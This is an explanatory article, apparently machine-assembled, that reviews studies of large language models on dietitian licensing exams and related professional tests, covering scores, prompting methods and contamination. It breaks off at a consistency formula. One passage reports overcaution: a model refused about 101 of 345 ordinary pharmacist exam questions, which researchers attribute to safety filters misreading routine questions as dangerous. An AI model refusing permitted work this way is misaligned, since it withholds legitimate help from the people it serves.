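# Large language models as nutrition and diet advisers: dietitian exam results and the evidence on counselling outcomes

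## What dietitians do, what their exam tests, and two ways to evaluate a model

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes answers to questions asked in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot are chatbots built on LLMs, and people ask them what to cook, how many calories to eat, how to lose weight, and whether a food is safe with a certain medicine. The answers are fluent and often correct, so researchers have tested how much of a dietitian's work an LLM could do. They have given models the multiple-choice exams that dietitians take, asked dietitians to grade the models' written answers, and checked model-written diet plans against standard nutrient targets. A few have had people use an LLM for some weeks and recorded what happened to their diets.

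Large language models now pass dietitian exams, but it is much less certain whether their advice helps people eat better, lose weight or feel better, because few researchers have measured it. Passing doesn't settle the question, since multiple-choice questions can test only a little of what a dietitian does with a client.

### How many people ask a chatbot about food

In a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026, 49 percent of US adults had used a chatbot, up from 33 percent in 2024. Good Morning America reported from the same survey that 20 percent used chatbots for diet and fitness information, the same share as for medical advice.

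That 20 percent could be a share of chatbot users or of all adults. The broadcaster's wording describes a share of chatbot users, which would be about one adult in ten. But the percentages in Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026), a chart from the same survey, are shares of all adults. If Pew counted diet questions the same way, the figure is one adult in five. The category also includes people who asked only about exercise.

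Other surveys give both lower and higher figures. YouGov found that 14 percent of Gen Z and 14 percent of Millennials used AI to understand nutrition and diet, and no other generation had a higher share. A survey released in January 2026 by the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics, the professional body for US dietitians, found that one in three Americans used tools such as ChatGPT for meal or weight-loss plans, according to BriefGlance's *The Digital Diet Trap* (2026). The higher figure is odd because asking for a meal plan is narrower than asking about diet, so fewer people ought to do it. The Academy also represents the profession that chatbots might replace, which is a reason to see its questionnaire before relying on its figure. A safer estimate is one in ten to one in five adults, or tens of millions of Americans.

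*From diagnoses to treatments why Americans use AI chatbots for health* (2026), a Pew Research Center report based on a June survey, lists convenience and cost among people's reasons. Some people wanted to work out a diagnosis themselves, and others wanted to understand something a doctor had told them. It can also be hard to see a dietitian. *The Effectiveness of MNT in Prevention and Treatment of Chronic Disease* (2026), a position paper from the Academy, covers medical nutrition therapy, the treatment dietitians give people with a nutrition-related condition or risk. The barriers it lists include too few dietitians in some areas, doctors who don't refer their patients, and insurers who don't pay.

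### What a dietitian does

A registered dietitian (RD) is a nutrition professional who has completed accredited study and supervised practice and passed a licensing or registration exam. Many American dietitians use the title "registered dietitian nutritionist", or RDN, for the same credential.

Dietitians in the US work through four steps: assessment, diagnosis, intervention, and monitoring and evaluation. According to the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics' *Nutrition Care Process*, the profession's standards require this sequence in every setting. In practice the steps overlap. For example, a dietitian may suggest a first change while still finding out what the client eats. The Academy wants to standardise the process while leaving dietitians to use clinical judgement to fit the care to each client.

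If a man with high blood pressure asks how much salt he can have in a day, an LLM will usually give a good short answer. A dietitian would first assess him by asking what he eats, what medicines he takes, who cooks, and what his recent test results were. She might learn that he works nights and eats mostly packaged meals from the shop next to his workplace. Her diagnosis would then link the problem (too much sodium) to its cause (no other food within reach during his shift) and to the evidence for it (his food diary and blood pressure readings). Dietitians write this diagnosis as a single sentence called a PES statement, which stands for problem, etiology, and signs and symptoms.

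Dietitians aim the intervention at the cause of the problem where they can, and treat the signs and symptoms only where the cause is out of their control, according to the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics' *Nutrition Intervention*. So the man and his dietitian agree on something like three home-packed meals a week, rather than a number in milligrams, and set a date to review the plan. When he comes back, she checks whether he followed it and whether his blood pressure changed. If the plan failed, she changes it.

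A determined person could get a lot of this from a chatbot by typing in the same facts, but he would have to know which facts mattered. The man in the example asked about salt and mentioned his night shifts only when someone asked him.

Counselling is the part of a dietitian's work least like answering questions. The profession distinguishes it from nutrition education. The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics (2014) defines education as teaching a client skills or knowledge for managing food choices. It defines counselling as a supportive process, based on a working relationship between counsellor and client, in which they set priorities and goals together and draw up an individual plan of action. Nutrition counselling is therefore repeated conversation in which an adviser helps a person set diet goals, deal with obstacles and keep to a change. It assumes that many clients already know roughly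 what they should eat. Someone who has read that vegetables are good for him but still doesn't buy any does not lack the knowledge that education provides.

### The registration examination

Candidates take the US examination after meeting the academic and supervised-practice requirements. They sit it on a computer at a test centre, with a basic calculator but no notes or phone. They have three hours to answer between 125 and 145 questions, each with four options, according to the *RD Exam Handbook* (2026) from the Commission on Dietetic Registration, the Academy's credentialing agency. Twenty-five of the questions are unscored because the Commission is trying them out for later use, and candidates can't tell which they are.

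The test is adaptive, meaning that the computer chooses the questions that best measure the candidate's competence. Candidates cannot skip questions or return to them. They get a scaled score from 1 to 50 and need 25 to pass. The number of correct answers needed for a 25 varies, because a candidate who gets harder questions needs fewer right, so a 25 does not mean half marks.

The claim that a model "passed" the dietitian exam is less precise than it sounds. The Commission keeps its questions secret, and every candidate signs an agreement not to copy or share them. Researchers therefore have to test LLMs on practice questions, some of which may have been in the model's training data. The result is the percentage of correct answers on a fixed set of questions, which doesn't convert into a scaled score. A model guessing at random on four-option questions would get about 25 percent.

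The questions come from four domains:

| Domain | Share of the exam | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Principles of Dietetics | 21% | Food and nutrition science; education, communication and technology; research |
| Nutrition Care for Individuals and Groups | 45% | Screening and assessment; diagnosis; planning and intervention; monitoring and evaluation |
| Management of Food and Nutrition Programs and Services | 21% | Management, staff, finance, marketing, quality and regulation |
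| Foodservice Systems | 13% | Menus, purchasing and production, sanitation and safety, equipment |

The topics in the exam's largest domain follow the four steps of a dietitian's work almost exactly. But a third of the exam is about running kitchens and departments, which the public is unlikely to ask a chatbot about. An overall score combines the two, so it doesn't show whether a model lost marks on equipment planning or on fibre.

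The examination tests more than memory. The Commission writes some questions to check comprehension and others to check application, where the candidate has to solve a problem or choose a course of action. A question can describe a patient in detail and ask what the dietitian should do next. But the question writer has already done much of the dietitian's job by supplying what an interview would reveal, picking out the findings that matter, and narrowing the possible actions to four, one of them right. This is a reasonable shortcut for human candidates, because other people have already had a chance to watch them work with real clients during supervised practice. An LLM that answers the same question has no record of supervised practice.

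The current outline expires on 31 December 2026, and a new one is due the next day. The Commission revises the outline every five years after a study of what dietitians do at work, and the current version is based on a 2020 study. If the new outline changes the domains or their weights, domain scores that researchers reported under the old one won't be directly comparable with later scores.

Candidates can currently retake the examination as often as they like if they wait 45 days between attempts. The Commission on Dietetic Registration's *RD Exam Overview* reports a May 2026 decision to limit people who become eligible from 1 January 2027 to eight attempts in their lifetime.

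### How people do on it

Many trained candidates fail the registration exam on their first attempt. Between January and June 2025, 1,314 graduates of accredited US programs took it for the first time and 860 (65.4 percent) passed, according to the Commission on Dietetic Registration's *Registration Examination for Dietitians* (2025). Including the small number of first-time candidates who came by other routes, such as those with foreign credentials, the pass rate was 64.7 percent.

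Pass rates are lower on retakes, at 37.4 percent on second attempts, 29.8 percent on third attempts and 20.6 percent on fourth or later attempts. More than a quarter of all sittings in those six months were fourth or later attempts, which pulled the overall pass rate down to 44.8 percent. Any comparison between a model and "the human pass rate" therefore depends on which of these rates is used.

Even so, if everyone who failed retook the exam up to twice and passed at the rates just given, between 84 and 85 percent would pass by the third attempt.

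A pass rate of 65 percent means that 65 in 100 candidates reached the standard, but it doesn't measure how many questions each answered correctly. Studies of LLMs mostly report the share of questions a model answered correctly. These percentages measure different things, so a model's score of 80 percent doesn't show that it outperformed 65 percent of dietitians, or any other share of them.

### Judging the output or judging what happens to people

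Researchers have two broad ways to evaluate a system like this. Intrinsic evaluation judges only its output. For example, a researcher gives an LLM 200 practice questions from a dietitian examination and counts the correct answers, without anyone following the model's diet advice.

Extrinsic evaluation judges a system by its effects on the people who use it. For instance, a researcher could recruit 200 adults who want to eat more fibre, randomly assign half of them to use an LLM as a diet coach for two months, and compare what the two groups eat at the end. In a randomised controlled trial (RCT) like this, a later difference between the groups can be attributed to the coach and not to the kind of person who likes chatbots. One RCT tested LLM diet coaching over seven weeks.

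Dietitians judge each other by both methods. With an audit tool called NCP QUEST, a reviewer can check that a dietitian's written notes include assessment, diagnosis, intervention and follow-up, and that these are connected. This is close to intrinsic evaluation, although the tool gives special weight to whether the notes record results. The Academy also runs ANDHII, a database where dietitians can log the outcomes of their clients' nutrition care. When the Academy argues that people with chronic conditions should have access to a dietitian, it relies on health outcomes rather than exam results. Its position paper on medical nutrition therapy cites better outcomes in many chronic conditions for patients who received the therapy than for those who had standard care or no such therapy.

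A system can do well on one kind of evaluation and badly on the other. A correct answer doesn't help a person who asked the wrong question, misread the reply, couldn't afford the food, or gave up on the advice after four days. But a coach with patchy knowledge of biochemistry might help someone a good deal by getting them to write down what they ate and come back the next day, because that is most of what some people need.

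Intrinsic results still matter, mainly for checking that a model meets a minimum standard. Good conversation doesn't make up for giving someone with kidney disease the wrong potassium limit, and an exam or an expert reviewer will catch that error far more cheaply and safely than a trial would. Exam questions also cost almost nothing to rerun when a new model comes out, while a trial takes months and tests whatever model was current when it began.

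Extrinsic results also need careful reading, starting with what the comparison group received. If an LLM coach beats no help at all, that is evidence it can help people who would otherwise have none, a large group given the gaps in access to dietitians. Showing that it can stand in for a dietitian would require a trial in which some participants see one.

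## Scores on dietitian examinations, by model, country and subject

Since 2023, researchers in China, Japan and the United States have tested LLMs on dietitian exam questions. The models answered between 43 and 94 percent correctly. Newer models generally did better, but much of the variation comes from differences in the questions. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT, scored 43 percent in Japan and 60.5 percent in China.

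### Two tests in China

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported one of the first results in *An AI Dietitian for Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus Management*, as part of a project to build a diet app for people with type 2 diabetes. China has about three clinical nutritionists for every 100,000 people, and they wanted to know whether an LLM could fill some of the gap. They gave ChatGPT a complete 200-question paper from the official guide to China's registered dietitian exam, word for word in Chinese. GPT-3.5 answered 121 questions correctly (60.5 percent) and GPT-4 answered 149 (74.5 percent). Sun and colleagues count both scores as passes.

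Of GPT-4's 51 wrong answers, 36 were classed as information errors, in which the model relied on a wrong fact or missed an important one in the question. Five were reasoning errors, two were miscalculations, and eight combined several kinds. Someone asking about food would find a wrong fact in a fluent answer harder to notice than a miscalculation.

Zhou, Min and colleagues (2024), in *FoodSky*, assembled 811,491 Chinese question-and-answer pairs on recipes, nutrition, food safety and related topics, and trained a smaller and a larger model on them. They tested both models on 628 questions from China's chef exam and 111 from its dietetic exam. The larger model answered 66.4 percent of the dietetic questions correctly with zero-shot prompting (a short instruction with no examples or reasoning steps) and 70.9 percent with five example questions in the prompt.

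The larger FoodSky scored 67.1 percent across both exams and GPT-3.5 scored 54.8 percent, but 85 percent of the questions came from the chef exam. FoodSky's lead was widest on recipes (65.6 percent against 48.7), still wide on healthy eating (73.1 against 59.1) and very small on dietary science (68.3 against 66.9). Its special training taught it a lot about cooking but rather little nutrition science that GPT-3.5 didn't already have.

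### One Japanese paper, five scores

In Japan it is easier to tell whether a model passed, because each question is worth one point and the pass mark is 120 out of 200. Only 56.6 percent of human candidates (9,254 of 16,351) passed in 2023, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *第４０回管理栄養士国家試験の結果について* (2026), a notice of exam results.

Nagamori, Kosai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids*, used that 2023 exam paper to see whether chatbots could help students revise. They left out 12 questions that contained figures or graphs and entered the other 188 in Japanese ten times, using a fresh session for each question. They tested ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, and the three styles of Bing, Microsoft's GPT-4 chatbot, now called Copilot. Bing's Precise style averaged 66.2 percent, Creative 61.4, Balanced 43.3, and ChatGPT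 42.8. With five options per question, guessing would give about 20 percent.

Bing Precise and Bing Creative were the only two of the four models to score above 60 percent, but on 188 of the exam's 200 questions. Bing Precise got about 124 right, enough to pass the full exam even if it had got all 12 omitted questions wrong. Bing Creative got about 115 right, so it would have needed five of those 12 to pass.

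Three styles of Bing's GPT-4 chatbot scored up to 23 points apart and only two passed, so knowing that a chatbot used GPT-4 was not enough to predict whether it would pass. The two styles that passed were slower, averaging 56 and 71 seconds per answer, compared with 23 seconds for Bing Balanced and 14 for ChatGPT. Nagamori and colleagues suggest that the products may have differed in their architecture, how they searched, or how much computing they used for each answer.

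*ChatGPT-4, an Artificial AI, Can Pass the Japanese National Dietitian Examination* (2023) reported a better result on the same exam paper. ChatGPT running GPT-4 was given the questions in English and answered 196 of the 200, getting 78.6 percent of those right. That fits 154 correct answers, which would be 77 percent of the whole exam and well above the pass mark. The English wording might explain why GPT-4 did so much better here than in Bing. But when Nagamori and colleagues machine-translated their questions into English in a preliminary check, overall accuracy changed little.

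### 1,050 American practice questions

The largest test, *Evaluation of LLMs accuracy and consistency in the registered dietitian exam* (Azimi, Qi and colleagues, 2025), used 1,050 multiple-choice questions from eatrightPREP, the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics' practice bank for the US registration exam. It tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro (released in February 2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024). Each model answered the whole set five times under each of four prompting methods.

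In tests by Azimi and colleagues using zero-shot prompting, GPT-4o averaged 91.9 percent, Gemini 1.5 Pro 90.8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 90.0. The lowest score across all 12 combinations of model and prompting method was 88.8 percent. The highest was 94.5 percent, from GPT-4o when it reasoned through each question several times and the majority answer counted.

The level all three models reached matters more than their order. Less than two points separate first place from third, and the usual margin of error for a score near 92 percent on 1,050 questions is about 1.6 points either way, so another 1,050 questions from the same bank could have changed the order. The scores barely changed across the five runs, but each run used the same questions, so this doesn't show how a model would do on different ones.

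### A questionnaire that students also answered

Azimi and colleagues could compare their scores only with published pass rates, which measure the share of people who passed, not the share of questions answered correctly. The best available comparison of chatbots and people on the same questions uses a test of general nutrition knowledge. In *Comparative analysis of AI on human nutrition knowledge*, Bragazzi, Monica and colleagues (2025) gave four chatbots an 88-point British questionnaire in January 2024. They compared the results with scores that other researchers had published in 2016 for 96 nutrition and dietetics students and 89 English students.

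ChatGPT scored 82 with GPT-4 and 79 with GPT-3.5, Microsoft Copilot scored 78, and Google Bard (now Gemini) scored 70. The dietetics students averaged 79.3 and the English students 67.7.

Bragazzi and colleagues also averaged the four chatbots' scores and found no significant difference from the dietetics students. This is weak evidence that the two groups perform equally well, because with only four chatbots, the chatbots' average could plausibly be anywhere from 10.8 points below the students' to 6.8 points above it.

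The questionnaire is also much easier than a professional exam. It was designed to measure what the public knows about food, and even respondents without a degree averaged 65.8 out of 88. GPT-3.5 earned 90 percent of the points, about twice its share on the Japanese dietitian exam. Matching dietetics students on the questionnaire shows that a chatbot has good general knowledge of nutrition, but a licensing exam covers more than that.

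| Study | Questions | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 200, China | GPT-3.5 | 60.5% |
| | | GPT-4 | 74.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 111, China | FoodSky, larger model | 66.4% |
| Nagamori and colleagues | 188, Japan | GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | 42.8% |
| | | GPT-4 (Bing Balanced) | 43.3% |
| | | GPT-4 (Bing Creative) | 61.4% |
| | | GPT-4 (Bing Precise) | 66.2% |
| *ChatGPT-4, an Artificial AI, Can Pass the Japanese National Dietitian Examination* | 196 answered of 200, Japan | GPT-4 (ChatGPT) | 78.6% |
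| Azimi and colleagues | 1,050, US practice bank | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.0% |
| | | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.8% |
| | | GPT-4o | 91.9% |
| Bragazzi and colleagues | 88 points, UK questionnaire | GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | 90% |
| | | GPT-4 (ChatGPT) | 93% |

All of these models are at least two years old, and there appear to be no published dietitian exam results for any model released in 2026. In related professions, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 96.8 and 99.1 percent on a Japanese pharmacist exam in *Near-Saturation Accuracy and Safety-Driven Refusals of Frontier Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026). GPT-5 scored 91 percent on practice questions for physical therapists, 83 percent for speech-language pathologists and 79 percent for occupational therapists in *Can GPT-5 Support Licensing Examination Preparation* (Muasher-Kerwin, 2026). A 2026 model would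 very probably also beat GPT-4o on the dietitian questions, although GPT-4o's scores were already high enough to leave little room for improvement.

Claude Fable 5, the fourth model in the pharmacist study, scored only 69.9 percent because it declined to answer 101 of the 345 questions, most of them in biology, pharmacology and similar subjects. It answered 98.8 percent of the rest correctly. The researchers suspect that safety filters mistook ordinary pharmacy questions for dangerous ones. Dietitian exams also cover biochemistry and drug interactions, so refusals may complicate future scores there too, and anyone who tests such a model on them will have to report refusals separately from wrong answers.

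### Easy and hard questions

The Academy's practice bank sorts its questions into four levels of difficulty. GPT-4o's errors rose steeply from one level to the next, even with majority voting, its best setting:

| Level | Questions | Average errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 149 | 0.6 | 0.4% |
| Moderate | 352 | 10.6 | 3.0% |
| Difficult | 392 | 22.4 | 5.7% |
| Expert | 157 | 24.4 | 15.5% |

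GPT-4o answered 94.5 percent of all questions correctly but missed about one in six expert questions. Expert questions made up 15 percent of the bank and accounted for 42 percent of the model's errors.

GPT-4o would get a smaller share of questions right on the real exam than the 94 percent it averaged on the practice bank. The exam is adaptive, so GPT-4o would soon see mostly hard questions, and its share of correct answers would fall towards the 84 or 85 percent it scored on expert questions. It might fall further if the exam has harder questions than the bank.

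In China, scores fell less consistently as questions became more complex. The official guide that Sun and colleagues used divides questions into level A (common theory), level B (thinking with the theory) and level C (complex situations, or linking theory to practice). GPT-3.5 scored 66.0 percent on level A, 60.0 on level B and 54.3 on level C. GPT-4's score fell from 80.0 percent on level A to 70.4 on level B, but was 80.0 on level C.

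GPT-4's score on complex cases is too uncertain to show that it was as good at them as at simple recall. The percentages fit an exam with 50 level A questions, 115 level B and only 35 level C, and 28 right out of 35 is compatible with a true success rate from about 64 to 90 percent. The American result is based on many more questions, and newer models still tend to do worse on hard questions. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.4 percent of the easy questions on Japan's medical exam right, 97.3 percent of the moderate ones and 93.2 percent of the difficult ones.

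### Strong and weak subjects

Azimi and colleagues sorted their questions by the four domains of the US exam. With zero-shot prompting, GPT-4o got 14.8 percent of the foodservice questions and 12.0 percent of the management questions wrong, compared with 4.9 percent in nutrition care and 4.1 percent in principles of dietetics. Foodservice questions often involve arithmetic, such as costing a menu or forecasting portions. Some principles questions test simple facts, such as which fruit has the most fructose.

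| Domain | Share of the real exam | Questions in the bank | Errors, zero-shot | Errors, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles of Dietetics | 21% | 237 (23%) | 9.6 (4.1%) | 7.0 (3.0%) |
| Nutrition Care | 45% | 392 (37%) | 19.4 (4.9%) | 20.8 (5.3%) |
| Foodservice Systems | 13% | 185 (18%) | 27.4 (14.8%) | 12.0 (6.5%) |
| Management | 21% | 236 (22%) | 28.4 (12.0%) | 18.2 (7.7%) |
| Whole bank | 100% | 1,050 | 84.8 (8.1%) | 58.0 (5.5%) |

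(The zero-shot figure for principles and the majority-vote figure for nutrition care come from subtracting the other three domains from the total.)

The question bank has proportionally fewer nutrition care questions and more foodservice questions than the real exam, but this has little effect on the overall scores. For majority voting, weighting each domain's error rate by its share of the real exam gives 0.21 × 3.0 + 0.45 × 5.3 + 0.13 × 6.5 + 0.21 × 7.7, or about 5.5 percent, the same as on the bank. For zero-shot prompting, the weighting lowers the error rate from 8.1 to 7.5 percent.

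Leaving out the foodservice and management questions changes the score more. On the 629 questions in the first two domains, GPT-4o made 29 errors (4.6 percent) with zero-shot prompting and 27.8 (4.4 percent) with majority voting. The overall score of 91.9 percent therefore slightly understates GPT-4o's accuracy on nutrition questions. Majority voting improved the score almost entirely on foodservice and management questions.

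The subject results from China and Japan differ from these and from each other. In China, GPT-4 did best in Public Nutrition and Nutrition Education, with 84.4 percent. In Japan, Nutrition Education was a weak field for all four chatbots, and Bing's better styles did not have their usual lead there. Basic nutrition was one of the stronger fields in Japan, and principles of dietetics was GPT-4o's best domain in the US, but in China both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored lowest in Food and Nutrition.

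Nagamori and colleagues attribute the Japanese result to the training data, which they argue contains much more about medicine and the human body than about specialised topics such as nutrition education. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and it doesn't by itself explain why GPT-4 did so well on the similarly named Chinese section.

The Chinese and Japanese results differ partly because the sections cover different material. The Chinese section includes government standards and regulations, nutrition surveys, community nutrition, chronic disease, and environment and health, as well as education. Japan's exam puts much of that into two separate fields, Public Nutrition and Social Environment and Health. The chatbots generally did well on Social Environment and Health, and on Public Nutrition even GPT-3.5 roughly matched the best of them. A model that was good at regulations and surveys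 but poor at teaching people about food could therefore score well on the Chinese section and poorly on the Japanese one.

GPT-3.5 scored 60.3 percent on the Chinese section and 60.5 percent overall, so only GPT-4 did better on that section than overall. Each subject also has few questions. Japan's 188 questions cover ten fields, fewer than 19 each on average, so one question can move a field's score by five points or more.

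The American exam has no separate score for education or counselling. Education is one topic within the principles of dietetics domain, and Azimi and colleagues place counselling skills within the nutrition care domain. GPT-4o did well in both domains, but most of their questions cover other topics, so these exam studies don't provide a usable score for counselling.

### Whether the models had seen the questions

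If an exam paper and its answer key were in the text an LLM was trained on, the model may remember the answers, a problem researchers call contamination. A remembered answer earns the same mark on a multiple-choice test as one the model worked out, but it is much less useful to a person whose situation differs from the one in the question.

The Japanese exam questions are the least likely to have been in a model's training data, and they produced the lowest scores. The health ministry posts the questions and official answers on its website, where Nagamori and colleagues got them, but Japan held the exam in February 2023. According to Bragazzi and colleagues, the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ran to September 2021. The tests that Nagamori and colleagues ran on 2024 versions are less certain to be free of this problem, because OpenAI had updated GPT-4 by then and Bing could search the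 web.

The companies behind GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini don't disclose their training data, as Azimi and colleagues point out, so outsiders can't check whether it contained the American practice bank or copies of its questions.

GPT-4o's error rate was nearly 40 times higher on expert questions than on easy ones, and its zero-shot errors were concentrated in questions that required calculation. This is indirect evidence that it was mostly working out the answers. A model that had memorised the whole question bank would do about as well on expert questions as on easy ones, since remembering "option C" is no harder for a difficult question. Some of the questions could still have leaked into its training data.

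Muasher-Kerwin reduced the risk of contamination by using practice questions that are not publicly available. GPT-5 scored 79 to 91 percent on them, lower than the scores on the public pharmacist exam. Contamination could account for some of that gap, but so could the newer models in the pharmacist study or the difference between professions. The pharmacist study acknowledges that it can't exclude memorised answers.

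A cleaner method is to use an exam that people sat after the model came out. *Performance of Large Language Models* (Takahashi, Kumakura and colleagues, 2026) came close to this, reporting that GPT-4o scored 85.5 percent on Japan's public health nurse exam of February 2025, nine months after the model's release. Researchers could do the same with Japan's dietitian exam, which has new questions every year. The March 2026 exam would be a fair test for any model whose training ended before then.

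### What a pass implies

GPT-4 passed a real Japanese dietitian examination, meeting the same pass mark as human candidates, 120 of 200 points. That year 56.6 percent of candidates passed, and the result does not show where GPT-4 would rank among those who did.

Azimi and colleagues write that all 12 of their model and prompt combinations passed, but for the US exam this is an inference, because percentages on a practice bank don't convert into its 1-to-50 scaled score. Muasher-Kerwin also notes that practice materials are checked less than a live exam, for which exam bodies calibrate each question's difficulty and keep the questions secure.

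Still, GPT-4o would probably pass the exam, though nobody can say whether it would score 30 or 45. The exam is designed so that people who have only just reached the required standard can pass, and because it is adaptive, it gives them questions they get wrong fairly often. A candidate who answers about 85 percent of the expert-level questions correctly is therefore unlikely to be near the borderline. A 2026 model would be even more likely to pass than GPT-4o.

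A passing score also reveals little about which mistakes a model makes, because exams treat a miscounted order of potatoes and a dangerous diet for a kidney patient as one error each. With zero-shot prompting, GPT-4o got about 19 of 392 nutrition care questions wrong, and the published totals don't show how many of those answers could have hurt someone. That number would be more useful than the overall score to a person taking advice from a chatbot. A few dietitians could easily find it by reading the wrong answers and grading the harm each might do.

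The exam format also helps the models. Every question in the American bank has one right answer among four options, while a person asking for advice usually needs several things to be right at once. On the nursing exam that Takahashi and colleagues studied, some questions require candidates to pick more than one option. GPT-4o got 89.1 percent of the single-answer questions right and 62.5 percent of the multiple-answer ones, while Claude Opus 4 got 94.6 and 75.0 percent. There were only 16 multiple-answer questions, and people also find them harder, since a half-right answer earns nothing. But the lower scores are still a concern when a diet has to suit someone's kidneys, medicines and budget together.

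Azimi and colleagues also note that the exam may not include the complicated cases that dietitians meet in practice, such as a patient with several diseases or a food that interacts with a drug. They add that scores don't measure whether a model would write a clear answer to an open question, take account of a person's medical history, or avoid advice that makes no sense in that person's culture. Bragazzi and colleagues describe similar limits to their questionnaire, which mostly tests recall.

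A failing score is easier to interpret than a passing one, because a system that can't choose the right option from five with the facts of the case written out is unlikely to do better when a user leaves out half of those facts. The free ChatGPT and Bing Balanced both failed the Japanese exam at a time when anyone could have asked them for diet advice.

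## How prompting, retrieval and repeated asking change the answers

GPT-4o got its best score on the American practice questions when Azimi and colleagues had it reason through each one three times and took the most common answer. The same method slightly lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score. Exam results therefore depend partly on how researchers ask the questions, while people at home mostly just type their question.

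### Four ways to ask the same question

In an invented foodservice question, a kitchen has to serve 150 four-ounce portions of cooked beef, and beef keeps 70 percent of its weight in cooking. Should the kitchen buy 26, 38, 54 or 61 pounds of raw beef?

With zero-shot prompting, the model gets the question, the four options and a fixed description of the task, and replies with an option.

Chain-of-thought prompting tells the model to work through intermediate steps before answering. The model might write that 150 portions of four ounces make 600 ounces cooked, that 600 divided by 0.7 is 857 ounces raw, and that this is about 54 pounds. This helps because an LLM produces text one piece at a time, and each step it writes becomes part of the text it continues from. A model that skips the steps could easily pick 38 pounds, the cooked weight, or 26, the result of multiplying by 0.7 instead of dividing.

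For self-consistency, Azimi and colleagues ran the chain-of-thought prompt three times independently and took the majority answer. This requires at least three times as much computing as running the prompt once.

For retrieval, Azimi and colleagues collected 125 articles, books and guidelines that the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics recommends as references for the exam, and split them into chunks of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). An embedding model converted each chunk and each exam question into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for passages on similar subjects. A search then compared each question's list with those of the chunks by cosine similarity, which for two lists *a* and *b* is *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|). This is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The prompt included each question and the chunks most similar to it.

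Azimi and colleagues used a new session for every question. These are the average scores over five runs, with the average number of errors on the 1,050 questions in brackets:

| Technique | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 91.9% (84.8) | 90.0% (104.6) | 90.8% (96.8) |
| Chain of thought | 94.3% (59.6) | 92.3% (80.6) | 88.8% (117.4) |
| Self-consistency | 94.5% (58.0) | 92.7% (77.0) | 90.0% (104.8) |
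| Retrieval | 92.8% (75.8) | 89.2% (113.2) | 89.7% (108.6) |

### Where reasoning in steps helped

Chain-of-thought prompting removed about 25 of GPT-4o's 85 errors and 24 of Claude's 105. GPT-4o improved most in foodservice, the domain with the most arithmetic, where its errors fell from 27.4 to 11.0, one fewer than with majority voting. It also improved in management, where many questions involve little calculation but require the candidate to work out a relationship that is only implied.

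None of GPT-4o's other settings beat plain zero-shot prompting on nutrition care, the domain closest to what the public asks about. Most questions in that domain presumably require knowing a fact or a guideline, and a model that recalls the wrong potassium limit will recommend the wrong diet even if it reasons carefully. Reasoning also corrected only a few of the expert-level errors. Even in foodservice, some miscalculations and rounding errors remained, and Azimi and colleagues suggest connecting the models to a calculator.

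GPT-4o's drop from 85 errors with zero-shot prompting to 58 with self-consistency is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the two methods had never missed the same question, chance would produce a drop that large only about one time in 40. They must have shared many errors, which makes chance even less likely. The study's significance test found no reliable difference between the two sets of answers (p = 0.34), but the error counts are better evidence, because that test, McNemar-Bowker, compares which letters the model chose. It checks whether switches from A to B are about as common as switches from B to A, and so on for every pair of letters, so it would miss 27 corrections spread evenly over the letters.

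Gemini seems to have made more errors with these techniques mainly because it sometimes replied that none of the four options was correct, which counted as an error. With zero-shot prompting it always picked an option. With chain of thought it gave about 20 such replies per run and made 20.6 more errors than with zero-shot prompting. With retrieval it gave about 13 and made 12 more errors, and with self-consistency it gave about 6 and made 8 more. Some of the zero-shot picks were surely wrong too, so the match isn't exact. Rejecting every option loses marks in an exam, but it might be more helpful to a person whose question has no good answer among the choices they had in mind.

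### Why the vote added almost nothing

Majority voting works well if a model's mistakes are independent from one run to the next. Suppose that each chain-of-thought run has a 94.3 percent chance of getting any given question right, which is GPT-4o's average. The majority is right when all three runs are right or when exactly two are:

0.943³ + 3 × 0.943² × 0.057 = 0.839 + 0.152 = 0.991

Voting should have raised GPT-4o's score to 99.1 percent, or about 10 errors on the whole question bank. The actual score was 94.5 percent, with 58 errors. Voting removed fewer than two of the errors that a single run made, instead of about 50.

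The calculation wrongly treats 94.3 percent, GPT-4o's average over all questions, as its chance of answering each question correctly. If GPT-4o always got the same 94.3 percent of questions right and the rest wrong, its average would be the same and voting would change nothing. The real results are close to this case.

Voting can lower accuracy on questions that a model usually gets wrong. If a model answers a question correctly 80 percent of the time, the majority of three answers is correct about 90 percent of the time. If it is correct only 40 percent of the time and otherwise always picks the same wrong option, the majority of three is correct about 35 percent of the time, and more votes lower that further. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this effect on hard science questions.

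Azimi and colleagues point out that their result doesn't fit earlier work in which self-consistency helped considerably. In the method's first tests it raised accuracy on grade-school maths problems by 17.9 points, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes this to separate runs making different mistakes. On the dietitian test, separate runs were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Each four-option question has only three wrong answers, one of which is often much more tempting than the others, whereas a maths problem with a free numerical answer allows many. Azimi and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each word, to 0 for every model. That was sensible for a study of consistency, but at 0 a model nearly always writes the likeliest next word, so the three answers put to the vote were nearly identical. A higher temperature might have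 produced more varied answers for the vote to choose between.

### How often a model repeats itself

Azimi and colleagues measured consistency, meaning how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again, with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

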